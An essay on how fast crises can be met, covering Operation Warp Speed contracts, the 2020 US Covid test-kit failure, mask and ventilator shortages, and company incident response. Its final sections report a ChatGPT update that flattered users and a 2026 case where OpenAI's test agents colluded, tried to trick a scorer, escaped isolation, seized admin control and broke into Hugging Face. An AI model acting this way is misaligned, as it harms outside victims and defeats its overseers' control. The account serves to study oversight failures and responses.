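If five candidates each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9 percent. On average 2.5 of them fail, so a buyer who builds a factory for each should expect to waste about half the money. At the historical success rate of 16 percent, even six candidates would give only a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

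But the candidates' results were not independent, because all the Covid-19 vaccines in the programme trained the immune system to recognise the same target, the spike protein that the virus uses to enter human cells. If that target had been a poor choice, they could all have failed together. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance of this, and that each candidate had a 62.5 percent chance of success if the target was sound. Each candidate still has a 50 percent chance of success overall, and the expected number of failures is still 2.5. But the chance of at least one success drops from 96.9 to 79.4 percent, and adding more candidates aimed at the same protein cannot raise it above 80 percent.

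The programme's managers reduced this problem by choosing candidates that delivered the spike protein in different ways. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the protein. Viral-vector vaccines carry similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself. A safety or manufacturing problem with one method might not affect the others. The target they all shared turned out to be a good one, and regulators in at least one country eventually authorised a vaccine from each of the six teams. Ahuja and colleagues, who had assumed low chances of success and only a modest correlation between candidates, say that they may have underestimated one or both, or that the world may have been lucky.

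### What the government bought

The Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Operation Warp Speed together. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gives the program's goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccines, with the first available by January 2021. The managers planned to support eight candidates, two for each of four methods, but announced support for only six, which used three of the methods. They wanted vaccines that had promising early data, could enter large trials between July and November, and could reach more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

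The contracts had to get companies to build early, and Ahuja and colleagues compare two ways of doing that. *Push* funding covers a company's costs as they arise, whether or not the vaccine works. *Pull* funding promises to buy the vaccine if it succeeds. Suppose two firms each need a $100 million factory. A firm with an 80 percent chance of success will build it for a promised payment of $125 million, but a firm with a 20 percent chance needs a promise of $500 million. If the government wants both and can't tell them apart, it must offer each $500 million. Because it pays only for success, its expected total payment is $500 million, whereas reimbursing both factories would cost $200 million. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend mostly push funding, but for less than the full cost, so that firms with no realistic chance stay away. They also recommend some pull funding to reward speed.

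Most of the American contracts combined the two in roughly this way. Each of these contracts was for the manufacture or purchase of an initial 100 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

| Company | Method | Award | When the government paid | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorisation | Authorised 11 December |
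| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones, before authorisation | Authorised 18 December |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion, August 2020 | At milestones | Authorised 27 February |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones | No American application yet |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | No American application yet |
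| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones | Large trials not yet started |

These production awards came on top of earlier development money, such as the $430 million Moderna received in April for trials and for preparing to manufacture. The contracts' termination terms limited the government's losses. Officials could cancel Moderna's contract if its vaccine failed to win authorisation. If Janssen abandoned its vaccine, the government would owe the full price for finished doses and a proportion of it for unfinished ones. In all, the two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

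The American government agreed to buy Pfizer's vaccine, but paid nothing towards developing it and would have owed nothing if it had failed. Pfizer therefore risked its own money on early manufacturing, though with a guaranteed buyer if the vaccine succeeded. In return for taking the risk, it kept more control. Unlike the other five companies, it did not let officials into its factories to watch for problems, and it refused a clause that would have let another manufacturer take over if it stopped production.

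The government paid Pfizer $19.50 a dose. It paid Moderna $12.25 a dose, plus a $3 bonus because regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January. Spreading Moderna's $430 million in development money over the first 100 million doses adds another $4.30, for a total of $19.55. The near match is partly a coincidence, because that money also helped Moderna produce later doses, but it suggests that the government paid for risk either through a higher price per dose or through development money.

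Some sceptics go too far in concluding from Pfizer's success that the public development money was unnecessary. Pfizer was a very large company that could afford to lose a factory, and a buyer choosing in July could not have known that it would finish first. Ahuja and colleagues also note that the capacity Pfizer built in advance was too small to supply the world in 2021.

Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to give priority to 18 supply contracts by December 2020, so suppliers had to fill those orders first. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians installing foreign equipment. Because manufacturing had begun during the trials, several million doses were ready when the regulators decided. The regulators authorised the first two vaccines on Friday evenings, and DVIDS, the Defense Department's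 media service, reports that doses began arriving at vaccination sites by the following Mondays.

### The years before May 2020

Counting from the programme's launch makes vaccine development look faster than it was. Researchers had already started work on the vaccines in January, when scientists published the virus's genetic code. The first human trials had begun by the end of March, and the government had made its first awards, to Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi, in March and April. The first authorisation came about eleven months after the work began in January. BioCentury notes that no vaccine against a new pathogen had previously gone from discovery to approval in under four years.

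Counting from January also leaves out years of earlier work. In October 2013 the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA method. Janssen had already used its viral vector for an Ebola vaccine. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the emergence of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2012, researchers identified the spike protein as the likely target for a vaccine. In 2017 a team published a way to hold the MERS spike in the shape that provokes the best immune response, and Moderna and Pfizer both used the same technique for Covid-19. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) attributes the record speed to decades of such research.

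The earlier work let companies skip or postpone some steps. One company saw no need for separate animal studies of its Covid-19 vaccine because it had already run more than ten on other vaccines made with the same method, with no safety concerns. At least half of the six began human trials before completing some of their animal studies, either relying on data from related vaccines or running the animal studies at the same time. In June 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, told companies that they could use such knowledge where it applied. Without a promising target or method, a government could have spent the same money and still waited years for a first candidate.

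### The waits that money did not remove

Urgency shortened much of the paperwork between trials. One company told GAO that it would normally spend about six months studying its mid-stage results before starting a large trial, but took three weeks in 2020. How long the large trials took, however, depended on how quickly people fell ill. Researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, and a monitoring board compared the two groups once enough volunteers had caught Covid-19. *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022) explains that the board looked at the data only at points fixed in advance, and that the FDA wanted a vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective.

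Suppose 15,000 of a trial's 30,000 volunteers receive the placebo, and the board needs about 150 cases. If one person in 200 falls ill each month, the placebo group produces 75 cases a month and the board waits two months. If an effective lockdown cuts the rate to one in 1,000, the board waits ten months. Money helps somewhat, because paying for twice as many volunteers halves the wait. Pfizer recruited more than 40,000 people. Its final analysis counted 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, so the vaccine was about 95 percent effective.

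Extra volunteers could not shorten the safety follow-up. Watching a hundred thousand people for a week would not reveal a side effect that appears after a month. Both mRNA vaccines required two doses, three or four weeks apart, and the first authorisations relied on a median of two months' monitoring after the second dose. The length of this wait was partly a choice. The FDA usually expects at least six months of data for a full licence but accepted less for emergency use, and it says that most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination. Officials could have accepted an even shorter period, but only by exposing millions of healthy people to more risk. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief scientist, compared the task to driving a racing car within its safety limits. He said in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* (Simunaci) that his team had worked out which steps it could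 speed up and which it shouldn't.

Manufacturing was the next problem. Before the pandemic most vaccine plants were already in use, and the companies that fill and seal vials were especially short of capacity. One manufacturer waited between 4 and 12 weeks for materials that had usually been ready to ship within a week. Priority orders gave vaccine makers first access to reactor bags and chemicals but did not increase the supply, and by early 2021 officials reported that the orders were starting to crowd out makers of other medicines, including flu vaccine. Skilled staff were also scarce. Officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to check quality at two plants until the operators could hire their own, and the loaned staff were still at one of the plants in March 2021.

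In May 2020, Slaoui predicted that the programme would deliver a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, a figure BioCentury calls too high by an order of magnitude. Manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021. Releases averaged 8 million doses a week until mid-February, then 24 million a week until late March. At-risk spending had therefore bought a production line that was ready to start, but the companies still needed several months to bring it to full speed, as Ford had at Willow Run.

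### Three million people instead of twenty million

The programme's last target was to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020. Just over 3 million had received a first dose by 31 December, according to Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020). Limited production explains only part of the shortfall, because federal officials said they had distributed 14 million doses. CBS News' *The COVID vaccine rollout is falling millions of doses short. Here's why* reported that in late December officials changed the pledge from vaccinating 20 million people to making doses available.

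Hospitals, pharmacies and local health departments had to give the injections, and many were exhausted by the winter wave. Some needed new staff and better record systems. The federal government had made about $340 million available to states and other jurisdictions to prepare, roughly a fortieth of what it had committed to developing, making and distributing vaccines. It awarded $140 million of that on 15 December, the day after vaccination began. Federal planners had worked mainly with the states, so some local departments did not know how many doses would arrive or when. In September, GAO had recommended a national distribution plan.

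General Gustave Perna, who ran the programme's logistics, blamed the slow start partly on the holidays and late reporting. Providers had three days to record an injection, and states had another day to check the figures before passing them on. But a lag of a few days cannot explain the whole shortfall, because the problem was still visible two weeks into the new year.

| Date | Doses distributed | Doses given | Share given |
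|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2020 | About 14 million | About 3 million | Roughly a fifth to a quarter |
| 14 January 2021 | 30.6 million | 11.1 million | 36 percent |
| 27 March 2021 | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82 percent |

The January figures come from Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* and the March figures from GAO. Local services evidently took most of the winter to catch up. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, said on 31 December that the country had largely missed its chance to use the vaccine to prevent deaths expected in January.

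Much of this delay was avoidable. Hiring vaccinators in the autumn would also have been at-risk spending, because they would have had nothing to do if the trials had failed, but it would have cost far less than an unused factory.

### What earlier capacity was worth

Ahuja and colleagues estimate that the United States would have finished vaccinating its population in October 2021 if nobody had built factory capacity at risk. With the capacity it actually had, they expected it to finish in July, a gain worth about $390 billion. Under their own more ambitious plan, it would have finished in March, and the benefit would have been $167 billion larger. For the whole world, the same plan would have added $1.14 trillion.

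These estimates are uncertain. Several members of the team had been urging governments to spend more, so they were partly assessing their own advice. The calculation also depends on whether more money could have produced more capacity in time. Many experts in 2020 believed it could not, and the team finds that the worldwide net benefits are about twice as large if supply can expand freely. Capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, which is some evidence that money could expand supply. The dates also assume that people accept the vaccine as it becomes available, and many Americans never did. But the programme cost around $20 billion, so it would still have been well worth the money even if the estimated gain were several times too high.

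### How far the method transfers

Supporters of Operation Warp Speed often treat it as a general model. Overlapping steps, backing rivals and promising to buy the result are not specific to biology. Wartime planners had also ordered factories before they had finished designs. The Army's shell plant at Mesquite, which adopted an unproven process to save time, looks less foolish if it was one of several bets, although the Army had few good bets to make up for it. Glennerster and colleagues say one could make a similar case for investing in treatments, diagnostic tests and masks.

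The case against applying this model to AI is that vaccines had an unusually clear goal. Officials could state the goal in a sentence, a trial could show within months whether a vaccine met it, and governments were certain to buy one that did. Glennerster and colleagues recommend pull funding when the buyer can specify the innovation but doesn't know who will produce it, or how. They recommend push funding for research with no definite product in view, but funders then have much more trouble telling which projects deserve more money. A defence against AI-enabled attacks on water utilities would be hard to test in the way the FDA tested vaccines. A year without a successful attack might mean that the new controls work, or only that nobody has tried yet, and attackers would change their methods once they encountered the controls.

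I think the critics have the stronger argument, mainly because the portfolio calculation assumes that one success is enough. That is true of vaccines, because factories can copy one good vaccine for everyone. A software patch is similar, so a government could sensibly pay five teams to write one. But replacing the controls at one utility does not protect the next. When every job has to succeed, each additional job lowers the chance of overall success. If five jobs each have a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all five do is only 59 percent.

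At-risk spending could still save the utilities time. If the engineers in the earlier example started their ten months of work at the first warning, the total at ordinary pace would fall from 24 months to 14. At crisis pace, starting early would save only two months, because recognition and decision take only that long. Early spending is therefore most useful when politics is slow, but that is also when officials find it hardest to get permission. In the spring of 2020, few people objected to paying for factories that might never make a usable dose. In calmer times, an agency would need a fund it could already spend at its own discretion, and legislators who would tolerate failures.

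## Tests and protective equipment in early 2020

In early 2020, a few months before it backed six vaccines at once, the American government relied on a single test for Covid-19, which many of the laboratories that received it couldn't use. Hospitals also ran short of masks that spring. Officials had the same emergency powers and much the same sense of alarm as they did with the vaccines, so these failures help show which delays urgency doesn't remove and which it can make worse.

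### A faster route for one test and an extra step for others

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, usually makes the first American test for a new disease. It sends kits to public health laboratories, most of them run by states and cities. The Covid-19 kit used PCR, a method that copies chosen stretches of genetic material many times so that a chemical probe can detect them. The kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, named N1, N2 and N3. Before testing patients, each laboratory had to run the kit on samples with known contents and get the correct results.

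Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, and within four weeks CDC had sent test kits to more than a hundred laboratories. The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January. On 4 February he made a second declaration, which allowed the FDA to authorise unapproved tests for emergency use if developers showed a reasonable belief that they might work, a lower standard than usual. The FDA authorised CDC's test that day, one day after receiving the complete application.

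But the emergency made it harder for hospital and university laboratories to introduce their own tests. The FDA had long claimed the power to regulate tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, but it had mostly chosen not to use it, so laboratories could normally introduce such tests without applying first. Once the emergency rules applied, the FDA expected them to obtain authorisation before testing patients for Covid-19.

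Applying was difficult because developers had to prove their tests on samples containing the virus, which few could get. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that 173 of the 226 developers who had tried to obtain such samples found it at least somewhat challenging. Many people in the laboratory community didn't know they could apply.

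### Three weeks in February

On 10 February, CDC told the FDA that ten laboratories had a problem with the N3 component, which gave a signal even when a sample contained no virus. Two days later the number was 26, and six laboratories also had trouble with N1. CDC and a few other laboratories could still test, but no organisation other than CDC had an authorised test to offer.

The FDA was slow to see how serious the problem was. It dealt with test developers and had little contact with the laboratories using the tests, so it assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing. News reports suggested otherwise. When the FDA asked CDC on 21 February, CDC said that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit, but that these and its own laboratory were meeting the country's needs. Three days later, the laboratories' association wrote to the head of the FDA, asking him to let some of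 the laboratories use their own tests.

The authorisation slowed even a simple repair. Laboratories had to use the kit exactly as its label specified, so they couldn't just ignore N3, the component that caused most of the trouble. CDC first had to show that the other two components were enough, and the FDA agreed on 26 February, sixteen days after the first reports. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* later described an analysis of 2,437 specimens in which dropping N3 changed none of the positive or negative results, though CDC would have had fewer specimens to analyse in early February.

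CDC had sent out replacement kits by 28 February. The next day the FDA authorised a test from New York State and announced that qualified laboratories could start using their own tests before applying for authorisation, provided they had checked them and told the FDA. Seven laboratories did so within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

The authorisation rule seems to have been only one of the obstacles to testing, although critics often blame it for most of the lost month. Testing was still slow to start after the FDA lifted the rule on 29 February, and most developers could not get good samples until mid-to-late March. Lifting the rule at the beginning of February would have helped the few laboratories that were ready, but probably not many more. Manufacturing was less of a constraint, since two contractors produced millions of CDC's tests within weeks of the FDA allowing them to.

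The looser rules also let onto the market some tests that performed so badly that the FDA had to act against them. The FDA accepted evidence from small sets of samples, including artificial ones that developers made by adding viral material to human specimens. It let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without any review, and 164 such products were on the market by the end of April. Reviewing everything would also have been hard. According to FDA figures, the agency authorised more than 600 medical devices for the Covid-19 emergency, over ten times as many as in all earlier emergencies combined.

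### How the kits went wrong

CDC gave the job of making its COVID-19 test kits to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of roughly $200,000 to $300,000. The laboratory had never been set up to manufacture tests. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that on 15 January 2020 the laboratory's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, with skills such as quality control and manufacturing. The laboratory got about 13, some of them part-time. The lead scientist ended up managing the project, working on every part of it and then investigating the failure. Colleagues remembered the scientist pleading with other parts of the agency for help.

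The laboratory also needed artificial viral material to check its test. Outside manufacturers said they couldn't start for at least two weeks, so the laboratory pressed another CDC team to make the material in the same space as the test's ingredients. That team normally kept the two jobs apart because even a trace of viral material can contaminate a test, but it agreed to the request, with extra precautions.

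The shortcut may not have caused the failure. CDC's own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, concluded that artificial viral material contaminated N1 later, while the finished ingredients were in a research laboratory for quality checks. N3 had a design flaw that let its probe stick to another ingredient and produce a signal without any virus. An FDA official who visited in February had judged the design sound and blamed contamination alone.

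CDC should have found either fault before it shipped the kits, but it shipped them before finishing its quality control checks. It also had about four versions of its quality control procedures in use, because its laboratories kept documents in incompatible systems. Staff described daily pressure from every level of management to produce the test. An advisory committee later criticised CDC's planning and quality control, and found that people without expertise in diagnostic testing had sometimes made decisions about clinical laboratories (Medical Xpress, 2023).

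CDC could have adopted the test the World Health Organization was distributing. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, CDC made its own partly because scientists were developing both tests at the same time, and partly because of American rules for approving tests. The more avoidable mistake was having no second supplier.

### What South Korea had changed since 2015

South Korea found its first case on 20 January, the same day as the United States. It authorised its first commercial test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's test. By 7 February, 47 Korean medical institutions had passed proficiency checks and begun testing.

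The country had done much worse in 2015, when one infected traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and 186 people caught it. The government had no approved test and no procedure for authorising one in an emergency. Hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and officials needed time to work out which were accurate. Private laboratories and hospitals joined the testing in early June, when the number of patients was already falling.

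After MERS, the legislature gave the disease control agency more authority, and the government created an emergency authorisation procedure. *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) reports that the government also raised the budget for infectious diseases from $58 million to $135 million in a year, with about half going to research and development. In January 2020, officials called in some 20 companies and told them how to apply for authorisation, and the agency published its own testing method for them to copy. A professional society of laboratory doctors then helped compare each product with the agency's test, so officials could move quickly and still check the products.

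Park, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, measure how much this preparation helped. The government took about 60 days to bring private laboratories into testing for the Zika virus in 2016, but only 10 days for Covid-19. Both tests used PCR, so officials could reuse the procedures they had worked out for Zika. Park and colleagues warn that a less familiar pathogen or dependence on imported ingredients would have lengthened the wait, and that expanding testing always takes some minimum time.

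They work for the agency whose performance they describe, and other accounts are less flattering. They say that capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day once private laboratories joined. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* puts capacity at 3,000 tests a day on 7 February and 15,000 to 20,000 by the end of March. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, many experts thought the preparations since MERS were insufficient, partly because the government had never built the specialised hospitals. The ten days are good evidence of how quickly officials could open the system to private laboratories, but reaching full volume may have taken several more weeks.

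South Korea and the United States both used emergency authorisation, so the procedure alone can't explain the difference between them. In South Korea, it let private institutions start testing without waiting for ordinary approval. In the United States, it let the CDC get its test authorised faster, but it also required laboratories to get authorisation they didn't usually need.

Having several suppliers also limits the damage from a defect. Suppose the first supplier's test is ready on day $a$ and the second's on day $b$, and that repairing a fault in the first would take until $r$ days after day $a$. With two suppliers, the time lost is

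$$\min(r,\; b-a)$$

CDC's replacements for its faulty test kits came 24 days after the original test was authorised, and New York's test came a day later, too late to save any time. Korea authorised a second company's test on 12 February, eight days after the first. A similar fault in the first Korean test would have delayed testing by about eight days, provided that the second company could make enough tests and that its test did not have the same fault.

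Governments also rely on a few specialists to test AI systems. The American centre that examined Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026 could publish its methods and accredit outside laboratories in advance, as Korea did. Those laboratories would give it a second opinion when a test was faulty and more capacity when several models needed checking at once.

### Masks and the machines that make them

An N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of very small airborne particles. Its middle layer does most of the filtering. A factory makes this layer by forcing molten plastic through rows of tiny nozzles into streams of hot air, which stretch it into extremely fine fibres, and then charging the fibres so that they attract particles. Other machines weld the layers together and attach the straps. A federal laboratory has to approve each model, and a hospital has to check that the model fits each staff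 member who will wear it.

The federal stockpile should have covered the first months, but the government had distributed roughly 85 million N95s from it during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive administrations never fully replaced them. In March 2020 a senior health official told senators that the country had about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion N95s it might need in a year of a severe pandemic.

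Imports couldn't fill the gap. China made about half the world's masks, and early in the year it kept most of its own output and bought more abroad. Germany and France restricted exports in early March. In April the White House asked 3M, the largest American maker, to stop sending American-made N95s to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that other countries would retaliate, and the two sides agreed that the company would import 166.5 million masks over three months, mainly from its factories in China. Export bans, like other orders to stop an activity, took effect quickly, but they only changed which countries had shortages.

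Some measures did provide masks quickly. Most N95s had gone to builders and factory workers, and on 2 March the FDA allowed hospitals to use those models too. 3M had also kept spare machinery since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and started it up in January. By its own figures, its American factories made about 22 million N95s that month and 35 million in March. Further growth needed new equipment, and only a handful of companies built the machines for the filter layer. In the spring they quoted delivery times of around half a year, as mask makers worldwide tried to order at once. 3M reached about 50 million a month in the summer and planned for 95 million by October, which would still have been a third of the rate implied by the estimate of 3.5 billion a year.

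Federal agencies also wasted time, mostly waiting until mid-March to place large orders. On 22 January Mike Bowen, who ran a mask company in Texas, offered to restart idle production lines that could make about 7 million N95s a month, but the federal health department did not accept. Bowen had expanded during the 2009 pandemic and nearly gone bankrupt when his customers returned to cheaper imports, so he wanted a lasting commitment. Accepting would have helped some hospitals in the spring, but 7 million a month was less than 3 percent of what a severe pandemic might require.

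### Ventilators that came after the peak

In late March, hospitals in New York feared that they would run out of ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients who can't. General Motors and Ventec, a small company that made a few hundred ventilators a month, converted a car-parts plant in Indiana to build more. They delivered the first machines in mid-April, about a month after they began working together, and finished the government's order of 30,000 around the end of August.

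That was very quick for a complicated medical device, and it was possible because Ventec already had a working design. But deaths in the first wave peaked in mid-April, and the contract called for only about 6,000 machines by the beginning of June. By then doctors had learned to treat many patients without ventilators. At the end of the summer the government cut short several other contracts because its stockpile was full. The late machines were still useful as insurance against the larger winter wave, but they could do little for hospitals that were short of them in April.

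The government had tried to prepare. In 2010 it hired a small Californian company to design a cheap portable ventilator and planned to buy up to 40,000. A larger manufacturer bought the company in 2012, and the project ended two years later with no ventilators delivered. A second company had an order for 10,000 when the pandemic began but had not delivered any either.

### Mistakes and floors

Some of the delays came from steps that could not be done faster, some from avoidable errors, and others from a failure to invest earlier.

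| Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Up to four weeks to design and make a first test | Partly a floor |
| Faulty test kits, 10 to 28 February | Error, made likelier by years of low investment |
| No second authorised test until 29 February | Error, plus a shortage of virus samples |
| Almost no masks in reserve | Failure to invest |
| Large mask orders only in mid-March | Error |
| About half a year for new filter machinery | Floor |
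| Months to build ventilators in large numbers | Floor, after earlier contracts had failed |

Whether a delay counts as a floor, meaning a minimum time, or as a failure to invest depends on the date. In March 2020, nobody could buy a filter machine for delivery in April, so the wait was a floor. In 2015 the same wait would have done no harm, because the government could have ordered the machine and stored the masks. A failure to invest therefore becomes a floor once the crisis starts. Korea's work after MERS had the opposite effect, reducing the minimum time for bringing in private laboratories.

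The test-kit delay was largely due to ordinary incompetence, so it isn't good evidence of the limits of urgency. CDC could have finished its checks, and the FDA could have authorised other developers or let laboratories drop N3 sooner. A planner shouldn't treat those three weeks in February as the shortest possible delay. Competence alone would not have prevented the delay in masks, because even a perfectly run government that started in January with an empty stockpile would have had to wait for machinery.

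Even the mistakes with the kits were linked to the hurry, since managers wanted the test immediately and a small team skipped steps that a slower project would have completed. A government that expects urgency to shorten its response should also allow time for the errors that urgency makes more likely. Suppose a rushed job saves ten days but has a one-in-three chance of a fault that takes 24 days to fix. The average saving is two days, and if the fault occurs, the job finishes two weeks later than the careful version.

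Avoidable errors do not disappear once everyone knows about them. American testing ran into delays again during the mpox outbreak of 2022. As partial fixes, the health department wrote a plan for extra laboratory capacity, and the FDA published draft rules on unauthorised tests in 2024. But GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) found that, more than five years after the faulty kits, the department still had neither a national testing strategy nor a standing forum to coordinate one. Both are mostly matters of organisation and do not require new manufacturing capacity.

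## How fast companies respond compared with governments

In February 2020, American officials took sixteen days to let laboratories drop a faulty component from the first Covid-19 test. By contrast, the American security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update in 78 minutes in July 2024. CrowdStrike could see in its own data that customers' computers were going offline, it controlled the servers that sent out the update, and it didn't need a new law or a regulator's permission to withdraw it. AI companies have much the same advantages, so they might be able to hold off a danger while governments decide what to do.

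A company's response has four steps, which can take very different lengths of time:

- *Detection* is noticing that something is wrong and finding the cause.
- *Containment* is stopping the harm from spreading.
- *Disclosure* is telling the people affected and the public.
- *Lasting repair* is undoing the damage and removing the cause.

Most of the fast company response times are for containment, which is like a stop order that a company gives itself. Lasting repair is closer to the building stage of a government response. Disclosure matters to governments because officials can't recognise a danger that only the company knows about.

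### Two quick withdrawals

CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. Many of these crashed again each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

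CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 percent of its Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' machines, were online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. These figures compare all its sensors with the week before, including those on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still offline on 24 July was probably higher than 3 percent. The company contained the outage in little more than an hour. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, it published its full analysis of the cause on 6 August, eighteen days after the outage.

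OpenAI had an easier problem to fix in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company released it on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Free users had the previous version back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

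OpenAI could switch ChatGPT back to an earlier version without users doing anything, because it controls the servers ChatGPT runs on and still had a version that worked. But switching back could not undo advice that people had already followed, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. It also didn't correct the training that had produced the flattery. OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training methods and add safeguards, which takes longer than restoring an old version.

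### The Hugging Face attack

The incidents of 2026 were harder to detect because the harm happened on other organisations' computers. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the usual safeguards and was running the models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

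METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and the attack grew out of their attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

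Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity inside the company's own systems, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. The two companies shared information and found that some of these matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

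Hugging Face could see the break-in but not the tests that led to it, while OpenAI had records of the tests but had not connected them with the break-in. A company may need a victim's help to understand what its systems have done elsewhere, even if it can see everything on its own servers.

OpenAI staff began containing the incident within hours of the alert. According to the company's technical report, they stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models mainly responsible, but they then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Even with full authority over its own computers, OpenAI needed more than a week to find everything it had to switch off.

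### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's response looks slower if we measure it from the earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several of them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared message board and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

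On 5 July, after a server failed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline that day, rebuilt it with tighter controls, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The repair closed the route to the internet that staff knew about, but early on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI therefore had two weeks of warning between the June alert and the attack, or more than six weeks counting from May. Stopping the tests would have taken hours, and the staff on call already had a way to do it. Almost all of the delay came from staff not recognizing how serious the activity was, even though OpenAI had plenty of data. The case fits poorly with the idea that companies respond quickly because they have the data.

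OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance in early July. The company accepts that some early signs could have led to a quicker response. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that it now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors find worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. Under this rule, staff would need a reason to continue a test like the one they let run in June because they saw no need to stop it.

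OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company designed the final system after studying this attack, so the claim is weak evidence about how well the system will detect other attacks.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer, without waiting for a government order.

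| Company | What it paused | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August; the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, by outside partners and briefly by its own staff | Weeks at most | Resumed by 31 August with new controls |
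| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most resumed by 31 August; some still awaited checks or better monitoring |

In August, OpenAI said that a significant amount of work on Astra, its next model, remained paused until staff had moved it to more secure systems. The company admitted that the changes had been very costly and had caused delays. Its monitors alone use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work they monitor.

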